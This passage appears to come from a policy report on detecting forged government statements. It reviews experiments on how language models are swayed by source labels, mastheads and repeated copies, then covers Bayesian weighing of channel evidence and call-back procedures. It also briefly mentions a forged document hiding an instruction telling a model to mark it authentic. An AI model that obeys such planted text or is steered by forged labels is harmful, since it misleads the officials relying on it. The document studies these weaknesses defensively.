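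Schuster and colleagues found a clear ranking of sources, while Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost no response to reliability, but their tests differed in two ways. Schuster and colleagues compared different kinds of source, using facts on which the models had no prior information. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news websites with one another, and each claim was set against the model's own earlier answer. Both results make sense if models readily distinguish a government agency from an anonymous account but barely distinguish a careful news site from a careless one.

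Models that read images also respond to how a source looks. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed seven small models mock screenshots of news pages. They kept the article the same, changed the masthead (the outlet's name at the top of the page) and asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds were about 550 to 1 for "yes" under *The New York Times* masthead and about 100 to 1 for "no" under the *National Enquirer* masthead.

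The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One version cited named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The badly sourced version still got a "yes" at odds of about 5 to 1 under the mastheads of four respected outlets, while the well-sourced version got a "no" at nearly 3 to 1 under four tabloid mastheads. Overall, the masthead counted for about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence.

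The ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 across the seven models and was above 1 in five of them. A logo with the outlet's name hidden also changed the main model's answer substantially, as did a web address in the browser bar. The web address outweighed the evidence in four of the seven models, while a famous journalist's byline did not outweigh it in any.

Liao and Cao's question makes the result look worse than it is because it was about the news source rather than the article. A sensible reader could answer "yes" for a respected newspaper that had printed one weak story. The models also detected the weak sourcing. When the researchers asked the main model whether an article cited specific named sources or records, its answers depended almost entirely on the text and hardly at all on the outlet's name.

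The finding is still relevant to forgery, because every page in the main experiment was in effect a fake. *The New York Times* had not published any of the articles, but the models gave them more credence because they carried its name. The forged radiation bulletin of May 2025 used the same method, imitating the appearance of a Pakistani government document.

### Repetition and independent reports

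The high ranking of government sources did not survive repetition. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting table from social media, and presented the social media version in three ways:

- Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table: all 13 models now favoured the social media version. The average shift was 34 percentage points.
- One account, with the same table printed twice: all 13 models again favoured it, with an average shift of 30 points.
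- Two accounts named above a single copy of the table: the models stayed with the government's version, and the average shift was only 6 points.

The number of sources therefore mattered much less than the number of times the text appeared. A person who reads the same post twice has learned nothing new the second time, but these models changed their answers as if they had. (People make a similar mistake. Psychologists call it the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate after a single repetition.)

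Repetition could harm a ministry that tells the truth. Its denial may appear once, on its own website, while dozens of accounts copy the forgery. If a search returned ten copies of the forgery and one of the denial, models like these would reach the wrong answer, even though they usually give weight to government sources.

Zhang and colleagues tested some newer models on circular reporting and got better results. In one version of a case, two messengers pass on the same original record. In another, each passes on a separate record. Support for the reported answer was higher with separate records, by 75 points in GPT-5.4, 42 in GPT-6 Sol and 27 in Claude Opus 4.7. It should be higher, because two separate observations are stronger evidence than one observation relayed twice.

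When one messenger simply repeated a message, support changed by less than 3 points in GPT-5.4, rose by 17 points in Claude Opus 4.7, and fell by 23 points in GPT-6 Sol. The repeated message contained no new evidence, so neither of the two larger changes was justified.

The models in these cases were told which original record each message came from. A crisis system may lack that information, because reposts of a forged letter rarely state their origin. GPT-6 Sol's response also depended on how the researchers built the case. In another part of the same study, whether messages came from a shared record or separate ones changed its choices by less than 1 point. A system that processes official statements should therefore trace copies to their origin and group them before the model weighs them.

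The order of the text can also affect a model's answer, though it should be irrelevant. Qwen3.5-27B chose an answer 44 percentage points less often when the evidence for it came first, while InternVL3.5-14B chose it 39 points more often. GPT-6 Sol's choices barely changed. A developer can detect the problem by running the same documents in both orders. If the assessment changes, the system should report that the evidence is inconclusive.

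### Instructions that helped

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use information they had already recognised. They restated the relevant facts just before the question, including each source's record and which reports shared an origin. In Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping the sources' records from 1 point to about 26 points. Putting the same facts in a structured list did not increase the effect further.

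A general rule helped much more. The model was instructed to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports were independent and when the events had happened. It was also instructed not to count repeated reports from one origin as independent support or decide based on the order of the text alone. With the list and the rule together, the effect reached 64 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 65 in Qwen3.6-27B.

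Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the three models, hardly responded to the sources' records under any of these conditions, though the rule did make it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins. All three models still answered correctly in every case that a trusted record settled, so the extra text did no harm there. The researchers did not test the rule on models from other companies.

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared four instructions:

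- Rate the source's reliability before answering: the models became more sensitive to reliability, although the correlation with the professional scores was still only about 0.09.
- Consider whether the original answer was correct: the models kept correct answers more often.
- Think step by step: the models improved on two measures of whether they moved towards the truth.
- Treat the claim as new evidence and update more for reliable sources: the models became more sensitive to reliability, but they changed their answers too readily and abandoned correct ones more often.

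The last result matters to anyone who writes instructions for a crisis system, because telling a model to take reliable sources seriously can make it too willing to believe any source.

Telling the main image-reading model to judge only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet had the largest effect, reducing the masthead's weight relative to the evidence from 1.79 to 0.05. Liao and Cao also found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with low credibility. When they added this pattern as the model read pages with respected mastheads, the gap between respected and tabloid outlets fell by 41%, which is good evidence that the model used the pattern to reach its answers.

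A decision-support system should not be instructed to ignore the source of an official statement. A news report about a reservoir can be true whoever publishes it, but a threat of war has a different meaning coming from a defence minister than from a stranger. The system should not rely on the stated source until someone has checked it, but should still treat the sender's identity as important.

### Training a model to resist repetition

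Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. The instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

They then retrained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, through distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's answers. The teacher, an unchanged copy of the model, received each pair of conflicting tables once. The student received the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated, and learned to match the teacher's answer. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers then tested the student on government agencies and social media accounts, which did not appear in training.

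The retrained model was also instructed to consider credibility. When an unattributed table appeared twice against a government agency's table, the repetition shifted the model's answer by 45.9 points before training and 9.6 points after. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Against social media accounts, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

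The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would have worked just as well in this test. Real-world copies are harder to find because people paraphrase, translate and crop them. Retraining may help with those, but nobody has shown that it does.

Retraining of this kind also strengthens whatever ranking a model started with. If the forgery carries a ministry's name and the repeated posts come from people who can see that nothing has happened, the retrained model would be more likely to favor the forgery. Those people might be independent witnesses, in which case a system should count them separately.

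### What a forged ministry statement would exploit

Suppose a document on a foreign ministry's letterhead announces that the country's forces will strike at midnight. A journalist at the border reports that the barracks are quiet. The ministry's past announcements have nearly always been accurate.

The experiments give reasons to expect a model to lean towards the document. The document names a government source, the type that ranked first among the older models. If the model sees the page as an image, the letterhead and emblem may strengthen this tendency, although Liao and Cao tested news outlets, not ministries. Copies on social media could also add to it.

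GPT-6 Sol got a perfect score in the binder test by following the source with the better record, but doing so could become a weakness when official statements are forged. The ministry's record comes from its own announcements, so it is no reason to trust a message from a forger using the ministry's name. A model that relies heavily on a source's record may therefore be more easily misled by a forged label than one that ignores the record.

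The remedy is to attach the track record to a confirmed sender instead of a displayed name. As with the Rubio account on Signal, the system should log the sender of the midnight threat as unknown until someone has checked the channel. An unknown sender has no track record. If the ministry confirms the statement, the model can give the ministry's record its full weight.

Telling a model that a claim's source has been verified may not make the model more sensitive to that source's reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with two small models, GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini, this time stating that the model had searched the web and "verified" that the website gave the figure. The models remained just as insensitive to the website's reliability. This is the closest that any of the four studies came to testing authentication, but it is not very close, because the verification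 was only a sentence in the prompt and the models had nothing to examine. The reported measure also does not show whether the models gave verified claims more weight in general.

The four teams tested models on cases about binders, birth dates, statistics and local news, mostly with fictional facts. These cases let the teams change one feature at a time, so the results are good evidence about how labels and repetition affect a model. But no team gave a model a copied letterhead, a hijacked account or a false caller ID and asked who had sent the message, and none set its questions in a crisis, where a wrong answer might lead to an attack. The results are weaker evidence about how often a real forgery would fool a model, since a real forgery might contain errors that the model could catch.

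### What developers tell their models about channels

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic asks Claude to match its trust in an information channel to the channel's security and never to assume that a channel is fully secure. Security depends partly on who can write to the channel and how easily someone could corrupt it. Anthropic also asks Claude to be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency, which are common in forged orders.

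Anthropic also tells Claude to treat an approval relayed by another AI agent as a report that someone approved the action, not as the approval itself, if that agent had no authority to give it. The same distinction applies to an embassy cable that passes on a general's supposed order.

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, by default give no authority to instructions in web pages, files or the output of other software. This should stop a model from following instructions in a forged statement, such as a hidden line telling it to mark the document as authentic. But a model that ignores such instructions can still report a forged threat as real.

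Anthropic's advice on channels is closer to what a foreign ministry needs, but it describes how the company wants Claude to behave, not how it actually behaves. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 33 points in the binder test when the sources' records were swapped. That test concerned the reliability of sources whose identity was never in doubt, so it can't show whether Claude would notice an insecure channel. A ministry that uses Claude or any other model should tell it what is known about each channel and test whether this changes its assessment.

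## Combining the evidence into a probability

The channel a message came through may suggest that it is genuine while its content suggests that it is fabricated, or the reverse. A decision-maker then needs an estimate that takes both into account. Since the 1940s, intelligence officers have recorded their judgements about channel and content side by side, using a scale called the Admiralty code. The code has no rule for combining the two judgements, but probability theory does.

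### The Admiralty code

The Admiralty code gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out the definitions, shortened here:

| Letter | Source | Number | Content |
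|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubt of authenticity, trustworthiness or competency | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubt | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but fits other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubt, but valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: fits some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubt | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, but no other information exists |
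| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter and number need not match, so a report can be an A5 or an E1.

In 2008, President Zardari received a threatening call that appeared to come from India's foreign minister. Indian officials were already blaming a Pakistani group for the Mumbai attack, so the threat fitted some of what Islamabad knew, which makes its credibility a 3. An officer who trusted the caller ID might have considered the minister a usually reliable source and rated the call B3, but one who noticed that nobody had verified the caller's identity would have rated it F3.

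The definitions make the first mistake easy because they combine authenticity, trustworthiness and competence in one letter. A minister's good record can hide the fact that nobody has checked whether he is really the caller. The number rates whether the content is true, not whether the named office said it. Russia's "dirty bomb" charge and a forged version of the same charge would both be rated 5, although only the first is evidence of Moscow's intentions.

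In an essay that the CIA has since released, Sherman Kent, who ran the agency's office of national estimates, also objected to having "possibly true" in the middle of the scale. Almost anything is possible, so the phrase gives a reader no idea of the odds.

### Ratings that influence each other

NATO tells officers to judge the source and the content independently, but they seldom seem to. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace published a study of ratings from US Army field exercises. By Icard's count, 608 of the 695 ratings had the same position on both scales, such as B2 or C3, and 518 were B2. Some matching is natural because good sources tend to send true reports, but with three in four ratings at B2, habit is probably also involved. Irwin and Mandel suggest that officers are comfortable choosing B2 because it makes a report sound useful but not overconfident.

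In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), Samet tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. In one task, they saw either the letter (reliability) or the number (accuracy) from a rating and estimated the probability of each possible value of the other. Ten captains treated the two scales as independent, while the other 27 expected a good letter to come with a good number.

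In another task, the captains estimated how likely a reported attack was to happen. On average they gave 38% to an A5 report, in which a completely reliable source says something improbable, and 75% to an E1 report, in which an unreliable source says something that others have confirmed. The number in the rating influenced 33 of the 37 captains more than the letter did. The captains also disagreed widely about what the labels meant. "Possibly true" meant a 40% chance to one captain and 80% to another.

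Later work makes it less certain that content outweighs source. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British analysts how likely information with various ratings was to be accurate. The analysts put E1 above A5, as Samet's captains had, but showed no clear preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. The results may differ because the analysts saw only the ratings, whereas the captains were judging a possible attack. Kelly and colleagues also re-examined a 2023 experiment by Mandel, Irwin and others, in which analysts had seemed less consistent when the letter and number conflicted. They did not find this effect when they used a different measure of error.

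When one rating influences the other, the same evidence can count twice. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a report is true, and the source's record multiplies those odds by four. The probability should be 80%. If an officer rates the content "probably true" only because the source is good, and a computer treats that rating as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability rises to 94% without any new evidence.

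Language models could make the same error, since many give extra weight to a government's name. A developer can reduce the risk by having the model assess the content before it receives the caller ID, verification badge or other channel-check results. The model still needs the name of the supposed author, because some governments threaten war much more often than others.

Samet recommended replacing the two ratings with a single probability based on all the evidence, while keeping a separate record of how often each source had been right. A single figure is easier to use, but it should come with the judgements behind it so that readers can find any mistakes.

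### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds. Odds of 4 to 1 that a message is genuine mean four genuine messages for every fabricated one, or a probability of 80%. For a message from a government, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × channel ratio × content ratio × confirmation ratio

- Prior odds: how many messages of this kind are genuine for each one that is fabricated, before anyone looks at the details of this one.
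- Channel ratio: how many times more probable the channel evidence, such as a matching caller ID, is if the message is genuine than if it is fabricated.
- Content ratio: the same comparison for what the message says.
- Confirmation ratio: the same comparison for the answer when someone contacts the supposed sender.
- Posterior odds: the odds after all this evidence. Dividing them by themselves plus one gives the probability.

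The last three are likelihood ratios. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the message is genuine, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is fabricated, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

"Genuine" here means that the named office made the statement, not that the statement is true. The US energy secretary's post about a tanker escort would have scored close to 100% even though there was no escort, so the truth of a statement needs a separate estimate.

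An analyst can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent among genuine messages and also among fabricated ones. For example, matching caller IDs must be as common in hoaxes that contain a threat as in hoaxes that do not. Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* (2000) makes a similar assumption in a model of partly reliable sources, which do better than chance but are sometimes wrong. The model assumes that each source's report depends only on the fact in question, not on what the other sources report.

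Five copies of one forgery are a single piece of evidence, so circular reports shouldn't be counted as independent. A statement's source and its style may not be independent either, because someone who can break into a ministry's account can probably imitate its style as well. When weighing the style of a statement from that account, the analyst should therefore ask how convincing such intruders' fakes are, rather than how convincing fakes are in general.

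### The 2008 call in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose four out of five callers who claim to be a foreign minister are genuine. A threat of war occurs in 2% of genuine calls and 50% of hoaxes. The caller ID matches the ministry's number in 95% of genuine calls and 30% of hoaxes.

| Evidence | If genuine | If a hoax | Ratio | Probability that the call is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
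| None yet | | | | 80% |
| The caller threatens war | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 14% |
| The caller ID matches | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 34% |
| Then either: the minister's office denies the call | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 3% |
| Or: the office confirms it | 90% | 5% | 18 | 90% |

Of 1,000 such calls, 800 would be genuine and 200 would be hoaxes. A threat would occur in 16 of the genuine calls and 100 of the hoaxes, so a call with a threat has a 14% chance (16 out of 116) of being genuine. The number would also match in about 15 of those 16 genuine calls and 30 of those 100 hoaxes, which raises the chance to 34%.

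With these figures, the call is about twice as likely to be a hoax as genuine, even after counting the Delhi number, which Pakistani officials treated as near proof that the call was real. An AI system that logged "the number matches" and "the number is in the ministry's directory" as separate evidence would wrongly put the probability that the call was genuine at 62%.

The last row shows the risk of relying on one confirmation. An Indian official wrongly confirmed the call to American diplomats, and an analyst using these figures would then have been 90% sure of something that had not happened. But the ratio of 18 is appropriate for someone who would know whether the call was genuine. If officials without direct knowledge confirm 70% of genuine calls and 30% of hoaxes, a confirmation from one of them raises the probability only to 54%.

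In the table, the call-back goes unanswered 5% of the time in either case, so an unanswered call would leave the probability at 34%. But if ministers are harder to reach before a war, an unanswered call is some evidence that the threat is real, and Condoleezza Rice had reason to be alarmed when she could not reach India's foreign minister.

Real ministers make more threats during a crisis. If threats occur in 20% of genuine calls instead of 2%, the probability that the call is genuine is 62% after accounting for the threat and 84% after also accounting for the caller ID. A denial then lowers it only to 22%.

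The rise from 34% to 84% comes entirely from an assumption about how ministers behave, and nobody knows anything more about the caller. A leader who sees only "84% genuine" could easily think someone has traced the call. The system should show the ratios beside the combined probability so the leader can see that the channel evidence is as weak as before.

The higher figure may also be wrong. Hoaxers follow the news, so a crisis probably brings more hoaxes as well as more real threats. If half of such calls are hoaxes, the result after accounting for the caller ID is 56%. An analyst who adjusts for the increase in real threats but ignores the increase in hoaxes will believe too many fakes.

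### Skilled forgers and compromised channels

Skilled forgers write what the real office would probably say, which pushes the content ratio towards 1. If hoaxes were worded so well that the content gave no clue, the matching caller ID would raise the probability that the call is genuine from 80% to 93%. The content ratio should therefore be estimated for the forgers likely to target a foreign ministry, not for the careless ones whose fakes are easiest to find.

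A compromised channel also pushes the channel ratio toward 1. If every hoaxer could display the ministry's number, caller ID would have a ratio of 1, and the estimate for the threatening call would stay at 14%.

A digital signature is much weaker evidence if even a few forgers have the key. Suppose that a valid signature appears on 99% of a ministry's genuine statements and on one in 1,000 fakes from people without the key. If no forger has the key, a valid signature is 990 times as likely on a genuine statement as on a fake. If 5% of fakes come from someone who has stolen the key, about 5% of all fakes have valid signatures, and the ratio falls to about 20. Stronger cryptography would barely raise it, because almost all the remaining risk is theft. More generally, if one fake in 20 comes from someone who controls a channel, no check of that channel can have a ratio above 20.

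### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows how often hoax callers threaten war, so a sceptic could fairly say that Bayes' rule turns guesses into a figure that looks like a measurement. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains why such estimates are hard to check in national security. If generals gave many battles a 70% chance of success, a researcher could check whether they won about 70% of them. But important events are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and many of the most important judgements are secret.

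One reply is that people who avoid numbers still have to guess. Samet's captains were guessing when they read "possibly true", and nobody could see that their guesses ranged from 40% to 80%. Numbers can also preserve useful detail. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) examined 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to the broad categories used by intelligence analysts made them less accurate. But those forecasts were about questions whose outcomes became known. Estimates about forged threats get much less feedback, so the finding supports precision less strongly there.

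A better reply is to vary the guesses and see what changes. This table starts from the calm version of the 2008 call and changes one number at a time:

| Number changed | First guess | Range tried | Probability after caller ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1, up to 9 to 1 | 11–53% |
| Genuine calls that contain a threat | 2% | 1–20% | 20–84% |
| Hoaxes that contain a threat | 50% | 30–70% | 27–46% |
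| Hoaxes with a matching caller ID | 30% | 10–80% | 16–60% |

The 34% figure is clearly too precise, and an honest report would say that the evidence so far does not settle the question. If all four guesses are wrong in the same direction, the answer could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. The table also shows that the most useful thing for analysts to find out is how often that minister makes threats. Diplomats who have dealt with him may know.

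A call-back separates the possibilities much better. No result in the table is above 22% after a denial or below about 70% after a confirmation. The case for calling back therefore holds even if the other numbers are not exact.

The call-back figures are also guesses. President Zardari still believed the threat after the real minister had denied it, perhaps because he thought a minister might threaten war in private and then deny it. If ministers deny half of their genuine threats, a denial in the crisis version lowers the probability that the threat is genuine only from 84% to 74%. His doubts about the denial were more reasonable than they look, although he had little evidence for them beyond the caller ID.

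Analysts should agree on ranges for these numbers before a crisis, and ordinary software should do the multiplication. A language model can identify which evidence is present, but it may invent a different ratio each time someone asks.

### When the message changes trust in its source

The calculation so far treats the channel's reliability as fixed while the analyst reads the message, but a strange message also makes people doubt its source. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who tells you the Earth is flat. You may find the idea very slightly more likely than before, but you will also trust the speaker less. The paper cites experiments by Collins, Hahn and others which suggest that people do reason like this.

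A simple model with invented numbers shows both effects. An analyst is 80% sure that a source always tells the truth. If it doesn't, it makes claims at random and would make this one half the time. The claim has a 1% chance of being true. In 1,000 such cases, a truthful source makes the claim 8 times and a random source makes it 100 times, of which one is true. The claim is therefore true in 9 of the 108 cases where it is made. Belief in the claim rises from 1% to 8%, while trust in the source falls from 80% to 7%.

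Plausible claims can also raise trust in a source, which a forger can exploit. If a source starts at 50% trust and makes five separate claims that each had a 90% chance of being true, trust rises to 95%. A fake embassy account could gain that trust by announcing public holidays and visa hours for a few weeks. Easy predictions are weak evidence of who runs an account, so they should not count towards establishing identity.

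Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, analyse the same problem mathematically. Their example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so unusual that it suggests a scam. In their model, the reader works with a mixture of two probabilities:

probability used = t × s + (1 − t) × r

Here *t* is the reader's trust, from 0 to 1. The probability of the message is *s* if the source works as described and *r* if it does not. When *t* is 1, only the likelihood ratio matters, so a rare message is as convincing as a common one with the same ratio. The message's rarity also matters when *t* is lower.

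Suppose a ministry announces a mobilisation 80% of the time when its army is mobilising and 10% of the time when it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 8. A rarer announcement, with probabilities of 8% and 1%, has the same ratio. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the source is not compromised, and that a compromised source would make either announcement 10% of the time whatever the army is doing. The ratio falls to 7.3 for the common announcement and to 4.3 for the rare one.

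Noor and Yang show that a person who reasons this way still follows Bayes' rule but has a form of confirmation bias, because surprising reports reduce trust in their sources and so have less effect on beliefs. A crisis system built like this could dismiss a series of true warnings, rating the people who send them as less reliable each time. A check that does not depend on the content of the warnings, such as a call-back, can interrupt this cycle.

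*Who's the Expert?* (2022) uses logic instead of probability. Under its rules, a reader believes trusted sources and distrusts a source that reports something known to be false. If two doctors contradict each other about a patient's condition, at most one of them can be an expert on that condition. Expertise is specific to a subject, so a source can lose trust on one subject and keep it on others. The Indian official who wrongly confirmed the 2008 call worked on relations with the United States, and may have been an excellent source on that subject.

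### A logic for intelligence ratings

Icard proposes a logic based on what officers do instead of what NATO tells them to do. It starts with the content rating, from 1 to 6, and adjusts it using the source's letter rating to produce a single final score. This drops the false assumption that officers judge the two separately, and everyone who uses the logic combines the ratings in the same way.

However, content is a poor starting point for assessing forged official statements, because it is the evidence the forger controls most easily. Officers' preference for content is also not evidence that they are right to prefer it.

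Icard connects the scores to nine types of message, defined by whether the content is true, false or indeterminate and whether the source is honest, dishonest or imprecise. An honest source's mistake ranks above a true statement from a source who meant to deceive. None of the nine types fits a message that the named source never sent. A letter forged in an honest ministry's name is neither the ministry's lie nor its mistake, so an analyst has to establish who sent it before using the scheme.

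### When channel evidence should outweigh implausible content

Strong channel evidence should outweigh implausible content if a forger would be less likely to pass the channel check than the office would be to make the statement. In the calm version of the 2008 call, the odds that the call is genuine are 0.16 to 1 after accounting for the threat. A channel check needs a likelihood ratio above about 6 to make the call more likely genuine than not, and about 620 to bring the probability to 99%. Caller ID has a ratio of 3.17, which is too low for either. Adding confirmations from two people with separate, direct knowledge would bring the probability to just over 99%.

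How much certainty is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Risk, Trust, and Bias* (Lai, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for officers who use face-matching software at checkpoints. An officer should accept the software's answer without checking only if the probability that it is right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the loss from checking to the loss from wrongly accepting it. If wrongly believing a threat of war would be 1,000 times as bad as having to make a phone call, the threshold is 99.9%. The rule assumes that the check gives the right answer, and it leaves out the danger of waiting for that answer.

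The Zimmermann telegram passed this kind of test even before Zimmermann admitted sending it. A British forger would have needed to invent the text and also plant a coded copy in the telegraph company's files in Washington. The plan it described was surprising, but no one had observed anything that contradicted it.

Channel evidence should not prevail when a single break-in would explain all of it. In the Qatar hack, the news agency's Twitter account seemed to support its website, but the same intruders controlled both, so the Twitter evidence had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Channel evidence also should not prevail when the content conflicts with direct observation rather than expectation. Witnesses knew that the emir had given no speech, and no amount of evidence about the agency's website could outweigh their testimony.

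## Seeking confirmation before time runs out

In the invented example based on the 2008 call, the threat had a 34% chance of being genuine, and calling the minister's office was the best way to learn more. Such a call helps only if staff use the right number, reach someone who knows the answer, and get the answer before leaders feel they have to act.

### The call-back procedure

A call-back confirms a message by contacting the supposed sender through a separate route already known to be good. It has five steps:

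1. Record the message. Staff save its exact words, the time, the number or account it came from and any deadline it sets.
2. Look up the office in a directory that staff compiled and tested before the crisis. A number supplied in the message may lead back to the forger.
3. Contact the office by a different route. If the message came by email, staff should telephone, because an intruder who controls the mailbox would also receive a reply.
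4. Ask a second office, or an ally, that has its own way of knowing.
5. Log every reply with its time and route, the name and post of the person who gave it, and how that person knows.

If a leader has only ten minutes, two people can make the calls in steps 3 and 4 at once.

An open question, such as "Has your minister spoken to our president today, and about what?", is better than a leading one, such as "Did your minister threaten us?" An official who was on the line can supply details that staff can compare with the record, while one who is guessing has no suggested answer to agree with. An open question might have revealed that the Indian official who confirmed the 2008 call was mistaken.

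An AI system can do most of the recording and logging. It can also find the directory entry, point out that the number in the message doesn't match it, draft the questions and suggest which other offices would have direct knowledge. It can track the time and warn staff when a reply is overdue. Developers should make it impossible for the system to call any number or write to any address it found in the message.

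A person should contact the foreign government to confirm the statement. A foreign official has no good way to tell whose software is contacting them, and would be right to refuse to discuss a threat of war with it. An automated query could also cause alarm. If a ministry's system sent a neighbouring government a message asking whether it was about to attack, that government would have to check whether the message was genuine.

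### Lines that governments keep open

Some governments have set up routes for confirming official statements. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had to write to each other through slow diplomatic channels. President Kennedy's advisers also had to deal with contradictory letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as Miller (2024) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*.

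The direct link that the two governments agreed on in June 1963 carried text and was never a red telephone. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, with encoding devices that the two sides had exchanged. They chose text because phone calls would have depended on hurried translation, while written messages gave leaders time to read and think. Text has another advantage now that voices are easy to clone, since nobody has to judge whether a voice is genuine.

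The first American message, on 30 August 1963, was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", which tried out the letter and number keys. Each side then tested the line every hour. The Pentagon often sent trivia such as baseball scores, while the Kremlin preferred passages from Russian classics, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. These tests show that the equipment works and that someone is reading at the other end, and they spare operators from having to authenticate a channel mid-crisis. During the Six-Day War of 1967, the two governments used the link almost two dozen times, partly to explain American fleet movements that Moscow might have thought hostile.

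Nuclear risk reduction centres handle more routine traffic. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open one each, in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that staff contact each other every two hours to test the line. In 2022, while Russia was invading Ukraine, Washington and Moscow exchanged 2,073 notices under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. American watch officers translate incoming messages and pass them to the agencies that need them, according to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*.

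On 11 September 2001, US forces went on high alert after the terrorist attacks, while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the American centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The message could still get through because the centre was separate from the Pentagon's link.

In 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers running Russia's early-warning system. When the rocket appeared on the officers' screens, President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the risk reduction centre would have delivered the notice. That is plausible, though they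 concede that little public evidence shows how much danger the centres have prevented. The incident also suggests that an AI system could help by quickly searching every ministry's incoming messages for an explanation already sent.

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their armies' directors general of military operations. In 2004 the two countries agreed to update it and to add a line between senior officials in their foreign ministries. In 2020 the Arms Control Association noted that no direct link connected their nuclear command authorities.

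Contacts between the two generals helped confirm the ceasefire of May 2025. On 10 May, after four days of strikes, President Trump announced that American mediation had secured a truce. India and Pakistan both confirmed the truce that afternoon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that Pakistan's director general had called his Indian counterpart at 3.35 p.m. Indian time (Business Today's *India, Pak agree to stop action on all fronts*, 2025). The generals spoke again by hotline on 12 May (Dawn's *Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks*, 2025).

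Indian officials said the generals' call led to the ceasefire, while Trump credited the United States. An analyst who needed to know whether the armies had agreed to stop fighting did not have to resolve that dispute first, because both governments had confirmed the agreement.

### When nobody answers

North Korea stopped answering calls from South Korea in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial zone in response to missile tests. It did not answer again until 3 January 2018. The two countries had 33 telephone lines through the border village of Panmunjom, so the silence was not a technical fault.

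An unanswered call during those two years provided almost no evidence about any particular threat. Silence on a line that had passed its test an hour earlier would be far more worrying, although a cut cable could explain it. The log should therefore show when each line last worked and how often the other side normally answers.

Official accounts of a hotline's condition can also be confusing. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the old hotline with Washington was no longer in use because the two presidents had a protected channel with video (The Star's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024)). After President Biden left office, TASS reported that Peskov had said a hotline between the presidents remained in place. He may have meant different equipment. The hotline's latest test result is better evidence of its condition than either remark.

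Some hotlines have never had a realistic test. South Korea and China set up telephone links between their navies and air forces in 2008, but by 2020 they had reportedly used them only a handful of times and never in a simulated crisis. Staff who plan to rely on such a line should have a second way to seek confirmation ready.

### What makes two confirmations independent

Two confirmations are independent if a mistake in one does not make the same mistake in the other more likely. Suppose two officials each wrongly confirm a fake 5% of the time. If they check separately, both will wrongly confirm the same fake once in 400 cases. If the second official just asks the first, both will be wrong once in 20. If the second official does that only half the time, both will be wrong about once in 38, which is much closer to once in 20 than to once in 400.

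Two officials in different buildings can still depend on the same database, briefing note or telephone call. An intruder may control both their accounts, as in the Qatar hack. Two governments may also share a motive for giving the same answer.

To trace circular reporting, an analyst asks each source who told it and when, then follows the answers back to the earliest version. Copies often share details that separate observers would be unlikely to produce, such as a misspelt name or the same crop of a photograph. The analyst groups reports with a common origin and counts each group once. A report can belong to a group and still contain something new, for example if a journalist repeats a rumour about troops and then visits the barracks.

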